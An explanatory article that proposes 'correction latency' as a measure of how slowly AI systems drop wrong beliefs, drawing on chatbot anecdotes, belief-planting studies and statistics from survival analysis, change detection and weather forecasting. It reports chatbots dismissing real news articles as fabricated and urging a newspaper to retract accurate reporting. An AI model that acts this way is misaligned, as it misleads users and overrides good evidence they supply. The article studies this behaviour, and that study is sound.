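# Measuring how quickly AI systems revise beliefs after disconfirming evidence

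## What correction latency measures, and why accuracy does not show it

Correction latency is the time, or the amount of evidence, between the first evidence against an AI system's wrong belief and a lasting change in that belief. Most tests of language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) record whether an answer is right. After a wrong answer, a model may correct the error at the first contrary evidence, after much more evidence, or never, and correction latency measures this difference. It is a proposed measure, not an established benchmark, and it brings together things that researchers already measure separately under different names.

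*Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) describes the kind of case correction latency is meant to measure. On 6 January 2026, Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, had won the Nobel Peace Prize. The prize had been announced three months earlier, on 10 October 2025 (EBU Spotlight, *Netanyahu uses Google AI to generate image of Trump*). ChatGPT replied that Machado had never received it and that people were probably thinking of the Sakharov Prize, a European Parliament award. Earp pasted in a sentence from that week's New York Times that mentioned her Nobel. ChatGPT called the passage "factually wrong", suggested that the newspaper had confused the two prizes, and recommended a published correction. Earp then ran a web search and sent a screenshot of the results.

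The first of those replies was wrong because the model's training data did not include the news of October 2025. A language model learns from text up to a cutoff date, and companies retrain in batches because each round takes weeks or months, as the technology site Stuff explains. By the second reply, the news was in the conversation, but the model still got it wrong. An accuracy score counts both replies as wrong, so it doesn't show this difference.

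A longer record comes from *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, an April 2026 post on the blog In That Howling Infinite. The blogger had told ChatGPT that US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. ChatGPT disputed this, and when the blogger listed news outlets, it asked for the text of an actual article. The blogger pasted one from the BBC, then one from the Associated Press, then a passage from the president's State of the Union address, then the whole address. ChatGPT dismissed each as a probable fabrication. Later that day, after the blogger shared headlines about a soldier who had bet on the raid and asked it to look into the matter properly, ChatGPT wrote that Maduro "appears to be in U.S. custody". The latency was about six items of evidence, over less than a day.

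The same post shows why the definition requires a *lasting* change. It reprints a column by Abe Gurko, who had argued with ChatGPT over whether Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. ChatGPT eventually conceded that he was, but when Gurko then showed it an edited draft about the argument, it answered that the mayor was Eric Adams. In the blogger's own conversation, ChatGPT also denied that Mamdani was mayor, and about three weeks later it had conceded only that it shouldn't have sounded so certain. A record that stops there gives a lower bound on the latency, and statisticians call such a case censored.

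People publish the conversations that went badly, so stories like these don't show how common the problem is. The British fact-checkers Full Fact come closer to measuring it. In February 2026 they began asking the major chatbots about claims they were about to publish fact-checks on, and they logged 39 major errors in the first five months. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's article, while others kept giving the wrong answer.

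### Belief, credence and the weight of evidence

"Belief" here means whatever a system's answers, stated probabilities or actions show it treats as true, with no claim about inner experience. This definition would be awkward to apply if a system said one thing and acted on another, but some evidence suggests that statements and actions can agree. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied models that pick promising candidates from a large set, receive results, and pick again. A second model read each reasoning trace and wrote down the probabilities it implied, which agreed well with the models' later selections.

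A credence is the probability a system gives to a claim. Disconfirming evidence is information that is less likely if the system's current belief is true than if it is false. That is a low bar, and evidence can clear it without being strong enough to overturn anything. Bayes' rule says how far a credence should move, and it is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

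The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a chatbot starts with a credence of 1% that Machado won the prize, which is odds of 1 to 99. A user pastes in a newspaper sentence that mentions her win. Users sometimes paste garbled or invented text, so assume the sentence is only 50 times as likely to appear if she won as if she didn't. The odds become 50 to 99, a credence of about 34%. A second report, independent and equally strong, makes the odds 2,500 to 99, a credence of about 96%.

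With these made-up numbers, an ideal reasoner still favors the wrong answer after one report and switches to the right one after two. So it is not a fault in itself that ChatGPT kept its answer after a single pasted sentence. But it looks bad that the sentence had no visible effect, since ChatGPT's second denial was as flat as its first and included advice to the newspaper.

That example assumes the documents are independent. If one user supplies all of them and that user is a forger, the fifth document adds little to the fourth. ChatGPT's replies about Maduro included much the same argument, describing the blogger's material as a "closed-loop information construct". The argument is reasonable, but it fits badly with what happened next, because the headlines that finally had an effect came through the same user.

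The Brier score of a credence is its squared distance from the truth, (p − o)², where p is the credence and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst score, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The imaginary chatbot scores 0.98 before any evidence, 0.44 after one report and under 0.002 after two. A test that asks only once yields just one of these scores, but measuring latency requires the sequence.

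Even the whole sequence of credences can mislead if it is scored only against the outcome. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, give an example in which forecasters put a product launch at 55%, read a credible hint that it is coming, and move to 70%. If the launch happens, a model that jumped to 100% on the same hint gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a model that moved to 70% gets 0.09. Yuan and colleagues therefore score models against the forecasters' 70% instead of the outcome, which gives the model at 70% a score of 0 and the model at 100% a score of 0.09. By that standard, the small models they tested (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) moved too little. The same problem arises with settled facts. On the numbers above, the right credence in Machado's prize after one pasted report was about 34%, although she had certainly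 won it.

### How the evidence arrives

An AI system can receive evidence as text in the conversation, as results of its own searches and actions, or through changes to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store the model's knowledge. The same fact can have very different effects depending on how the system receives it.

Earp supplied the correction as text in the conversation. Even when a model accepts such a correction, the old statement can still affect its predictions. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gave nine models, of up to 70 billion parameters, short texts that set a meeting for Thursday and then corrected the day to Monday. In eight of the nine, the old statement still shifted later predictions towards Thursday, by 0.6 to 2.3 nats compared with a control text that gave Thursday as the day of some other event. Nats are natural logarithms, so the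 old statement multiplied the odds of Thursday by between about 1.8 and 10, which may not be enough to change the model's answer.

Conversations also contain many turns with no evidence, and these shouldn't count towards latency. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 81 trivia questions it had already answered wrongly twice. Continuing the conversation without new information had fixed three of the answers by the tenth turn, and starting a fresh chat fixed none. Supplying the right answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. The model would seem nearly incorrigible if latency were counted in turns, but fairly quick to correct if it were counted in pieces of evidence, assuming that being given the answer counts as evidence.

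A system that can search or take actions can find disconfirming evidence itself instead of relying on the user to supply it. In November 2025, Storyboard18 reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had tried to persuade Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. Gemini 3 called his news articles and screenshots fabricated. Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the headlines and accepted the date. The simplest explanation is that a search result is harder for a user to forge than a screenshot, so its likelihood ratio is larger. But a search tool only helps when the system uses it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a test in which Wired magazine asked several chatbots about Maduro's capture within hours of the raid, and ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen".

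A system may also fail to use evidence it has found. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) examined eight game levels on which one attempt by a language-model agent was far less efficient than another. In six of the less efficient attempts, the agent worked out a useful rule and then misread evidence already in its own tool output. A note stating the missed fact improved the agent's next move, but advice to check did not. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) supplied complete evidence and varied only whether the context also contained a confidently worded wrong answer. The Nemotron model's accuracy was 16 percentage points lower when the wrong answer was present. Latency on this route therefore includes both the time until the evidence appears and the time from then until the system uses it, and a single number does not show which part is long.

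Retraining a model's weights is the slowest way to correct it. Researchers also edit single facts in the weights directly, and *BeliefShift* (2026) notes that the question of how language models should take in new information has come up mainly in that work. With either method, the delay depends largely on the developer. A model that repeats an outdated fact for eight months because nobody has updated it is slow in a different sense from one that rejects a newspaper article, though the difference may not matter to the person reading the answer.

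### Relatives under other names

Several recent works measure something close to correction latency without using the term. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. For each failed attempt, it identifies the decisive wrong belief and records how far the model got toward correcting it: doubting the belief, reasoning out the right alternative, giving up the wrong belief, or correcting it. Because this scale tracks the stage a model reached rather than the time it took, it can show a model dropping one wrong belief and adopting another, which latency misses.

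*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) uses the name "trajectory-level corrigibility". It studies diffusion language models, which write by filling in a masked text over many steps. The experimenters run the same generation several times, identical up to a chosen step, and at that step insert supporting evidence, misleading evidence or a message with no evidence. They also vary the step. Because the runs are identical until the insertion, any later difference comes from what was inserted, and latency can be measured from that step.

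Other terms describe slowness as a trait. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports "belief rigidity" in GPT-4.1. The model gambled over many rounds while playing a poor person, and its risk-taking showed almost no trend across rounds (a correlation of 0.03). Risk-taking is a loose measure of belief, since a gambler can learn the odds and keep gambling. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), simulated buyers learn from one another, and in one worked example their shared belief follows a more "stubborn" path than Bayes' rule prescribes. The group fails to settle because individual buyers overreact to the occasional signal that goes against it, so slow revision can result from individual updates that are too large.

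### What a slow correction costs

Reliability engineers have long rated machines by both how often they fail and how long repairs take, because downtime depends on the product of the two. The same reasoning applies to correction latency. Suppose System A is wrong on 5% of questions and stays wrong for 20 steps each time, while System B is wrong on 10% and stays wrong for 2 steps. A averages 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 wrong step per question, and B averages 0.10 × 2 = 0.2. A ranks higher on accuracy, but someone who works with the system for all 20 steps and acts on its current answers encounters five times as much error from A.

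Some real systems score well but handle evidence poorly. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs of research agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. On some routine workflows, such as molecular simulation, the best agents came close to the maximum score. Yet in 82% of the runs on workflow tasks, an agent gathered a result and went on without using it, which the success rate did not show. The runs were labelled by Claude Sonnet 4.5, itself one of the models tested, and ignoring a result is a fault only when the result should have changed something.

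Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* found a similar gap in six commercial chatbots in February 2026. Many scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions about the day's news but did much worse when a question's premise was slightly wrong. The false belief comes from the question, so this result is related to correction latency but does not measure it.

If the system's first answer triggers something irreversible, such as sending a payment or deleting a database, correction speed doesn't matter and A does half the damage of B on average. Most uses fall somewhere between the two cases. If an initial error does some one-off damage and each wrong step after that adds one unit, A's expected damage is 0.05 × (one-off damage + 20) and B's is 0.10 × (one-off damage + 2). The two are equal when the one-off damage is 16 units. Below that B is the better system, and above it A is. The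 one-off damage is probably below 16 units for a research assistant whose drafts a person reads before anything happens, and probably above it for an agent with access to a bank account.

Speed alone is also a poor target. The models in the biochemical study overreacted to new results, drawing more from them than a rational agent would, and a measure of speed alone would have given them a good score for it. A sycophantic chatbot, which gives way to any user who objects, would also have a low latency but would be useless. The aim should be to reduce delay beyond what the evidence justifies.

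The comparison of A and B has another weakness, which affects any ranking of systems by latency. A system that is wrong on only 5% of questions has probably already eliminated its easy errors. The remaining errors may be harder to correct, for example because the training text was unanimous and out of date on those facts. B makes more mistakes, including many that a single hint would fix. Part of the gap between 20 steps and 2 could therefore come from the questions rather than from how either system treats evidence. A fairer test gives both systems the same wrong belief to start from and the same evidence against it in the same order.

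## Defining the measure: the clock, the threshold and the comparison

To measure correction latency, an evaluator first needs a system that is wrong about something. The evaluator can either find natural errors, by asking many questions and keeping the ones the system answers wrongly, or plant an error, by putting a false claim into the prompt, the conversation or the training data.

### Natural and planted errors

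Natural errors are the ones users meet, but they raise the same selection problem as the comparison of Systems A and B, because a stronger system's remaining errors may be harder to correct. Suppose any system that gets a question wrong needs one piece of evidence to correct itself on 40 of a test's questions and eight pieces on the other 10. A weak system gets all 50 wrong, so its average latency is (40 × 1 + 10 × 8) ÷ 50 = 2.4 pieces. A strong system gets only the 10 hard ones wrong and averages 8. Both need the same amount of evidence on any question they both get wrong, yet the strong system's average latency is over three times as high. Comparing them only on questions that both got wrong removes this bias, but it discards 40 of the weak system's 50 errors, and two strong systems may share too few errors for any comparison.

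Studies that start from correct answers have the same problem in reverse. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) measured how many hostile follow-up messages it took for nine language models to give up a correct answer, and included only conversations in which the first answer was correct. That makes sense for the study's purpose, but it means that a weak model is tested mostly on easy questions, while a strong one is also tested on hard ones.

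Natural errors also leave it unclear why a correction is slow. The model may not know enough to see the mistake, or it may know enough and not use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, so they knew enough to see those mistakes. For the rest, either explanation could be right.

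Tsui's main experiment instead planted the same mistake (as simple as giving 3 for 1 + 1) either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. On average, 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the mistake was in their own answer. Ignorance can't explain that gap, since the models corrected the same mistake when it came from the user. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the gap. So a latency test that plants errors has to report whether they were in the user's message or the model's answer, because the same false statement may last much longer in one than in the other.

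Planting a belief has its own weakness, because the system may never really hold it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways: writing a persuasive system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation), editing the weights directly, and synthetic document finetuning, which trained the model further on 40,000 generated documents that treated the false claim as true. A second model then argued against each false fact over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the finetuned ones mostly kept it, except for some claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. An evaluator who planted errors by prompt would have recorded short latencies in that debate, mainly because the model had hardly believed the errors to begin with.

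Finetuning a separate model for every false fact takes a lot of compute. To avoid this, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its own fact in a special tag, and then put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B acted on a new false fact as its own knowledge 9% of the time before this training and 86% of the time after training on ten thousand facts. When the original model went along with a false fact, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. The trained model still abandoned the false fact when challenged more often than models finetuned on a single fact did.

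Planted errors are therefore better for comparing systems, provided the evaluator checks how firmly each system holds the belief before presenting any evidence. Indirect questions are one way to check. For example, a model that has accepted that cakes bake at 450°F should use that number when it writes code for an oven. The claims should also be equally plausible for both systems. Slocum and colleagues sort their claims into events after the training cutoff, invented but believable events before it, subtle technical falsehoods and plain absurdities, and found the absurdities hardest to plant. Natural errors remain better for estimating how long users of one system will keep encountering its mistakes.

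### When the clock starts and what it counts

The clock starts when the first disconfirming evidence reaches the system, which may be long after that evidence exists. In Earp's exchange about Machado's prize, the latency was at least 88 days counted from the announcement, but only a few turns from the pasted sentence. For an agent that searches on its own, it makes sense to record when the evidence appears in its tool output and when its belief changes.

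Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a wrong answer may be a slip that the model wouldn't repeat, with no lasting error for the evidence to correct. Asking the question twice before presenting the evidence catches many of these slips.

Turns are the easiest unit to count, and Li and colleagues followed conversations for up to eight turns. A latency clock could skip turns that contain no evidence. *CulSTAR* (2026), which studies how long chatbots keep to the cultural details of a conversation, similarly counts only the turns at which a given detail applies.

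Pieces of evidence differ in strength, so an evaluator can count the total weight of evidence instead of the number of items. Under Bayes' rule, the logarithms of independent likelihood ratios add up, so a newspaper sentence that favors the truth 50 to 1 is worth about 3.6 items that each favor it 3 to 1 (ln 50 ÷ ln 3). But someone has to supply the likelihood ratios, which are exact for colored balls drawn from a known urn and close to guesswork for a newspaper.

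Tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, are a suitable unit of time for reasoning models, which can change their answer several times before finishing a reply. For facts stored in a model's weights, days are more suitable because most of the delay is the wait for the next training round.

### Reading the belief

The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to ask it for a probability, but the reliability of the answer depends on the model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then tested how well a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as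 the model's degree of belief, could predict the answers. In the best models, one stated probability accounted for over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, but in weak models it was a much poorer guide. Many experiments on belief revision use small models, for which this method is least reliable.

An evaluator can also watch what the system does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and for a decision about the same patient in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other. The decisions contained some information about the patient's true condition that the stated probabilities lacked, though only a little in the strongest models.

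Actions are harder to interpret than stated probabilities because the stakes determine how sure a system needs to be before it acts. A bet that wins four units or loses one is worth taking at any probability above 20%, so a system that keeps betting on its old belief at those odds may already have changed its mind and still find the bet worthwhile. Smolin and Wilder also found that describing a decision as a bet, rather than as an equivalent choice about the losses from errors, often raised the credence weaker models needed before acting. An action probe of a weak model therefore partly measures its reaction to the betting description. The strongest models showed almost no such effect.

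A third option is to read the probability the model gives to the word "Yes" or "No" as its next token. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, did this after every message meant to talk a model out of a correct answer. They asked the probe question separately and left it and the reply out of the conversation history, so the probe could not affect later turns. The probe also detects when a model argues against the persuader at length and then gives the persuader's answer.

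That precaution is worth taking because asking a model to rate its confidence can change whether it keeps its answer. When Huang and colleagues added confidence ratings, the share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini kept its correct answer fell by an average of 18.7 percentage points. For Mistral 7B, a small open model, that share rose under several conditions.

The answer format can also affect the result. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, had ten open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters choose a candidate, then withdrew one reason for the choice. In half the cases, another reason still supported it. The models kept the right candidate in 46.7% of those cases when they answered directly, compared with 74.5% when they wrote a short line of reasoning first. Where the right answer changed, the format made little difference (93.1% direct, 91.8% with reasoning),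 so an evaluator who tested only those cases would have missed the format's effect on the others. A format that records only the final answer can also hide an old value's influence when that influence is not quite strong enough to change the answer.

Using the same model name doesn't guarantee the same measurement. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on a chess variant in which the opponent can secretly move royal status from one piece to another. Joshi asked for the model's move in one request and its belief about which piece was royal in another. On a Brier-type score, the model's beliefs were 0.053 worse than assigning equal probability to every piece. In a same-day comparison, a rebuilt version of the testing software gave a figure 0.043 lower than the original did. Joshi changed six things at once, so the experiment doesn't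 show which one mattered. In a trial of another format, reordering the list of pieces changed the answers 2 to 15 times as much as repeating the identical request did. If two laboratories report different latencies for two systems, the difference may come from their prompts.

### The threshold, and how long a change must last

Suppose the probe gives the system's credence in the wrong claim after each item of evidence. The evaluator chooses a threshold and a number of probes, m. The system counts as having dropped the claim if its credence stays below the threshold for m successive probes.

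latency = the smallest k for which the credence is below the threshold after items k, k + 1, …, k + m − 1

excess latency = latency of the system − latency of the reference updater on the same evidence

If a change didn't have to last, brief changes of answer would count as corrections. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) interrupted models at successive steps of their reasoning and made them answer. On multiple-choice and numerical problems, it found about three changes of answer per problem that soon reversed. With m = 1, the first of these could stop the clock. A larger m needs a longer test, because a change at the last item has no later probes to confirm it. Returning to the old claim is a fault only if the evidence hasn't shifted back toward it, which can be checked against the reference updater.

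Suppose a system starts with a credence of 0.9 in a false claim, or odds of 9 to 1, and receives independent pieces of evidence that each favor the alternative 3 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, each piece divides the odds by 3, so they go to 3 to 1, then even, then 1 to 3, then 1 to 9. A system that under-updates by moving only half as far in log-odds divides its odds by √3, or about 1.73, each time.

| Items of evidence | Credence under Bayes' rule | Credence of the half-speed system |
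|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.16 |

With a threshold of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives a latency of 3 items and the half-speed system has a latency of 5, so its excess latency is 2. With a threshold of 0.2, the latencies are 4 and 7, and the excess is 3. The system has the same fault in both cases, but the stricter threshold produces a larger excess because the lag builds up over more items. A firmer starting belief also increases the excess. From a credence of 0.99, the credence falls below 0.5 at item 5 under Bayes' rule and at item 9 in the half-speed system, an excess of 4.

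An excess latency therefore means little unless the threshold and starting credence are reported with it. The reference updater should also start from the system's own credence, as it does here, so that the system isn't penalized twice for its initial error. The ratio of the two latencies is steadier than the difference (5 ÷ 3 and 7 ÷ 4 in the example, approaching 2 as the evidence comes in smaller pieces), but the difference is the number of extra items a person has to wait through for a correction.

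A threshold of 0.5 is natural when there are two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The 0.2 threshold fits the bet above, where the old claim is worth backing until its probability falls below one in five. With many possible answers, a system's credence in the old claim can fall below either threshold because the system has moved to a different wrong answer, so the evaluator may want to require the right answer as well. Scoring the whole sequence of credences requires no threshold, but the result is no longer a delay.

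Excess latency can also be negative. A system whose belief drops from 0.9 to 0.3 on the first item has a latency of 1 and an excess of −2 at the 0.5 threshold. This is an overreaction, since one 3-to-1 item should have lowered the belief only to 0.75. Averages can hide such errors, because a system that is two items late on half the cases and two items early on the other half has an average excess of zero. Reporting the spread, or counting early and late cases separately, is safer.

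### Cases in which the belief never changes

Some systems will still be wrong when the test ends, and both of the obvious ways of handling these censored cases go wrong.

Huang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini began 3,488 conversations with a correct answer and then faced up to four persuasive messages. It abandoned the answer after the first message in 234 conversations, after the second in 577, after the third in 271 and after the fourth in 124. In the remaining 2,282, or 65%, it never did. Averaging only the conversations in which it gave way produces about 2.2 turns, which suggests that the model gives way quickly because the average leaves out the 65% in which it held. Huang and colleagues instead code the unchanged conversations as turn 6. They evidently include these in their published averages, since one average is 5.3 turns even though no change could come after turn 5. Applied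 to the counts above, that method gives 4.7 turns. Four messages are too few to establish the average time GPT-4o-mini takes to give way, so neither 2.2 nor 4.7 measures it.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they usually draw a Kaplan-Meier curve. At each step, the method takes the cases still under observation and unchanged, finds the share that changes at that step, and multiplies together the shares that did not:

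share still unchanged after step k = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₖ/nₖ)

At each step, n is the number of cases at risk and d is the number that change. The calculation for GPT-4o-mini follows.

| Turn | Still correct before the turn | Gave way | Share giving way | Share still correct after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,488 | 234 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 3,254 | 577 | 17.7% | 76.7% |
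| 3 | 2,677 | 271 | 10.1% | 69.0% |
| 4 | 2,406 | 124 | 5.2% | 65.4% |

The fourth column shows a pattern that an average would not: GPT-4o-mini was most likely to give way at the second message, and in conversations where it had not yet done so, the risk fell with each later message. Perhaps the remaining answers were ones the model would never have given up, but four turns are too few to tell. The curve stays above 50%, so the model has no median time to giving way within the test. The curve for Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model in the study, falls to 25% after one message.

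These changes were responses to persuaders who were free to make up facts. All the answers were right to begin with, so a fast fall in this curve is bad. The same calculation applies in a correction test, but there the model starts out wrong and the evidence is good, so a fast fall is desirable. Comparisons between models also face the selection problem again. The number of conversations ranges from 2,596 for Qwen 2.5-7B to 3,660 for Llama 3.3-70B, presumably because each model was tested only on questions it had first answered correctly.

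When every case runs for the same number of turns, as here, the curve is the percentage of systems still wrong. The Kaplan-Meier method matters more when cases end at different times, such as when an agent finishes its task or runs out of room for text. Suppose ten systems start out wrong. Two correct themselves at the first item of evidence, four cases then end early, and two of the remaining four systems correct themselves at the second item. Counting the interrupted cases as failures gives 60% still wrong, and leaving them out gives 33%. The Kaplan-Meier figure is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, because it includes the interrupted cases up to the point where they ended.

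This works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how close the system was to changing. A fixed limit meets that condition. The condition fails when users give up because a chatbot is stubborn, so a curve drawn from published arguments with chatbots would make the chatbots look more correctable than they are.

The usual single-number summary is restricted mean survival time, the area under the survival curve up to the end of the test. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used it in a computer version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent can take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Over 84,540 runs with eight mostly small or older models, agents waited 16.5 steps on average, counting runs in which they never took the small reward as 20. By the same calculation, GPT-4o-mini held its answer for an average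 of 3.4 turns out of a possible 4. The maximum has to be reported with the average, because a longer test would give a larger number for the same behavior.

If the reference updater crosses the threshold during the test but the system doesn't, the system is censored, and its excess latency is at least the length of the test minus the reference updater's latency. If neither crosses the threshold, the evidence didn't yet justify a correction, so the case can't count against the system.

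### Delay at a fixed rate of false alarms

A system that gives up its belief at the first objection has the lowest possible latency. Statisticians dealt with this problem long before language models existed, in work on quickest change detection. For example, an inspector watches measurements from a machine that may slip out of adjustment at any moment, and wants to notice soon after it does. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) notes that if only delay counts, the best policy is to sound the alarm at time zero. In the standard formulation, statisticians therefore limit how often false alarms may occur and minimize the delay within that limit.

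The best-known rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running score that starts at zero and sounds the alarm when the score reaches a set level:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + log of the likelihood ratio of the latest observation)

An observation that favors a change raises the score and one that favors no change lowers it, but never below zero. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging such rules by their worst-case average delay, comparing only rules whose average time to a false alarm is at least some chosen length (*Change, dependence, and discovery*, 2025). Page's rule comes close to the smallest possible delay when the limit on false alarms is strict. The review *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes it as exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion.

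The trade-off is steep, as a small calculation shows. In the example with the half-speed system, every item of evidence pointed the right way, which is rare in practice. Suppose instead that each report is right three times out of four, so that it favors one side or the other 3 to 1. Page's rule then amounts to keeping a count that rises by one for each report against the current belief and falls by one for each report in its favor, but never drops below zero. The belief changes when the count reaches a chosen threshold.

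| Count needed | Average delay when the belief is wrong | Average time to a false correction when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 reports | 4 reports |
| 2 | 3.1 reports | 20 reports |
| 3 | 5.0 reports | 72 reports |
| 4 | 7.0 reports | 232 reports |

Each extra step adds about two reports of delay and makes false corrections at least three times rarer. A system that takes 1.3 reports is not better at revising beliefs than one that takes 5.0 if they are just on different rows of this table. But a system that takes 5.0 reports and makes a false correction every 20 reports is worse than the rule on the second row, which has the same rate of false corrections and takes only 3.1.

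To apply this to an AI system, the evaluator needs a second set of conversations in which the system's belief is right. Some should contain misleading evidence, and others only empty challenges, which *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates from messages that supply new information. The system's false-correction rate is the share of these right beliefs it abandons. If the probe gives a credence, the evaluator can also set two systems' thresholds so that both abandon, say, 5% of their right beliefs, then compare latencies. This is the fairest comparison of how well the systems use evidence. It is less useful to someone choosing a chatbot, who will use the system without an adjusted threshold and so needs the latency and false-correction rate measured that way.

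Page's rule also bears on the choice of reference updater. Its floor at zero prevents old evidence for a belief from accumulating and offsetting new evidence against it. This suits questions whose answers can change, such as whether a machine that worked yesterday is broken today, or who is president of Venezuela. Thousands of training documents that call Maduro president provide little evidence about whether US forces captured him in January. The floor would be wrong for a question whose answer can't change, such as the boiling point of a compound, because old measurements count as much as new ones. For facts that can change, a reference updater that ignores the possibility of change will revise too slowly, and an equally slow system will show no excess latency.

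## How weather and other forecasters score revised forecasts

Weather services forecast the same moment many times. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its model every 12 hours, so it can forecast the weather for noon on a particular Saturday about 30 times beforehand. Each forecast uses newer measurements than the last, and afterwards anyone can check them all against what happened. A latency test has much the same structure, with evidence about one claim arriving in steps and a probe after each step.

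Meteorologists study these series largely because users dislike forecasts that jump about. *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks* (Richardson, Cloke and colleagues, 2024) describes a bad case from August 2020, when Hurricane Laura was heading for the US Gulf coast. For two days, ECMWF's successive forecasts alternated between a landfall in the west and one nearer the middle of the coast. Laura came ashore in Louisiana, on a path between the alternating forecasts. ECMWF made these ensemble forecasts by running its model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions, and used the spread of results as a measure of uncertainty. According to Richardson (2025), in *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts*, jumpiness is a key issue limiting the uptake of such forecasts.

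### Measuring the jumps

Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson, in *Forecast Inconsistencies*, compare whole weather maps. Their inconsistency index is

inconsistency index = average difference between two successive forecast maps ÷ average standard deviation of the values on those maps

The division adjusts for some forecasts varying more across the map than others. A change counts as a jump, or "flip", if the index is larger than half its usual size. Two jumps in a row in opposite directions count as a "flip-flop".

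For a single number, such as a temperature or a probability, there is a simpler measure. Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues (2021), in *Circular Flip-Flop Index*, adapt it to wind directions, but the basic version for n successive forecasts is

Flip-Flop Index = (sum of the sizes of all the changes − (highest forecast − lowest forecast)) ÷ (n − 2)

The score counts only back-and-forth movement. If the forecasts rise steadily from the lowest value to the highest, their changes add up to exactly the range, so the score is zero.

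Richardson and colleagues needed a measure for ensembles, where each forecast is a set of positions for the storm. They use a divergence, d, between two ensembles f and g:

d(f, g) = average distance between a member of f and a member of g − ½ × average distance between two members of f − ½ × average distance between two members of g

For example, one two-member ensemble might place the storm 0 and 100 km from a reference line, and the next might place it at 50 and 150 km. The average distance between members of different ensembles is 75 km. Within each ensemble it is 50 km (counting each member's zero distance from itself), so the divergence is d = 75 − 25 − 25 = 25 km. This is less than the 50 km shift in the ensemble's mean position because the two forecasts overlap. If all the members within each ensemble had agreed, d would have been 50 km.

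The average of d over all successive pairs shows how much a series of forecasts changed in total. To separate flip-flops from trends, Richardson and colleagues subtract the divergence between the first and last forecasts:

divergence index = (sum of d over successive pairs − d between the first and last forecasts) ÷ (number of forecasts − 1)

ECMWF's *Jumpiness*, a page of guidance for forecasters, uses three short series of temperature forecasts to show how the measures behave. When each forecast is a single number, d is the size of the change.

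| Pattern | Successive forecasts (°C) | Flip-Flop Index | Divergence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 17, 16, 15, 22 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Flip-flop | 17, 13, 16, 12, 18 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Trend | 18, 16, 16, 15, 14 | 0 | 0 |

In the flip-flop series, the changes of 4, 3, 4 and 6 degrees add up to 17, the range is 6, and (17 − 6) ÷ 3 is about 3.7.

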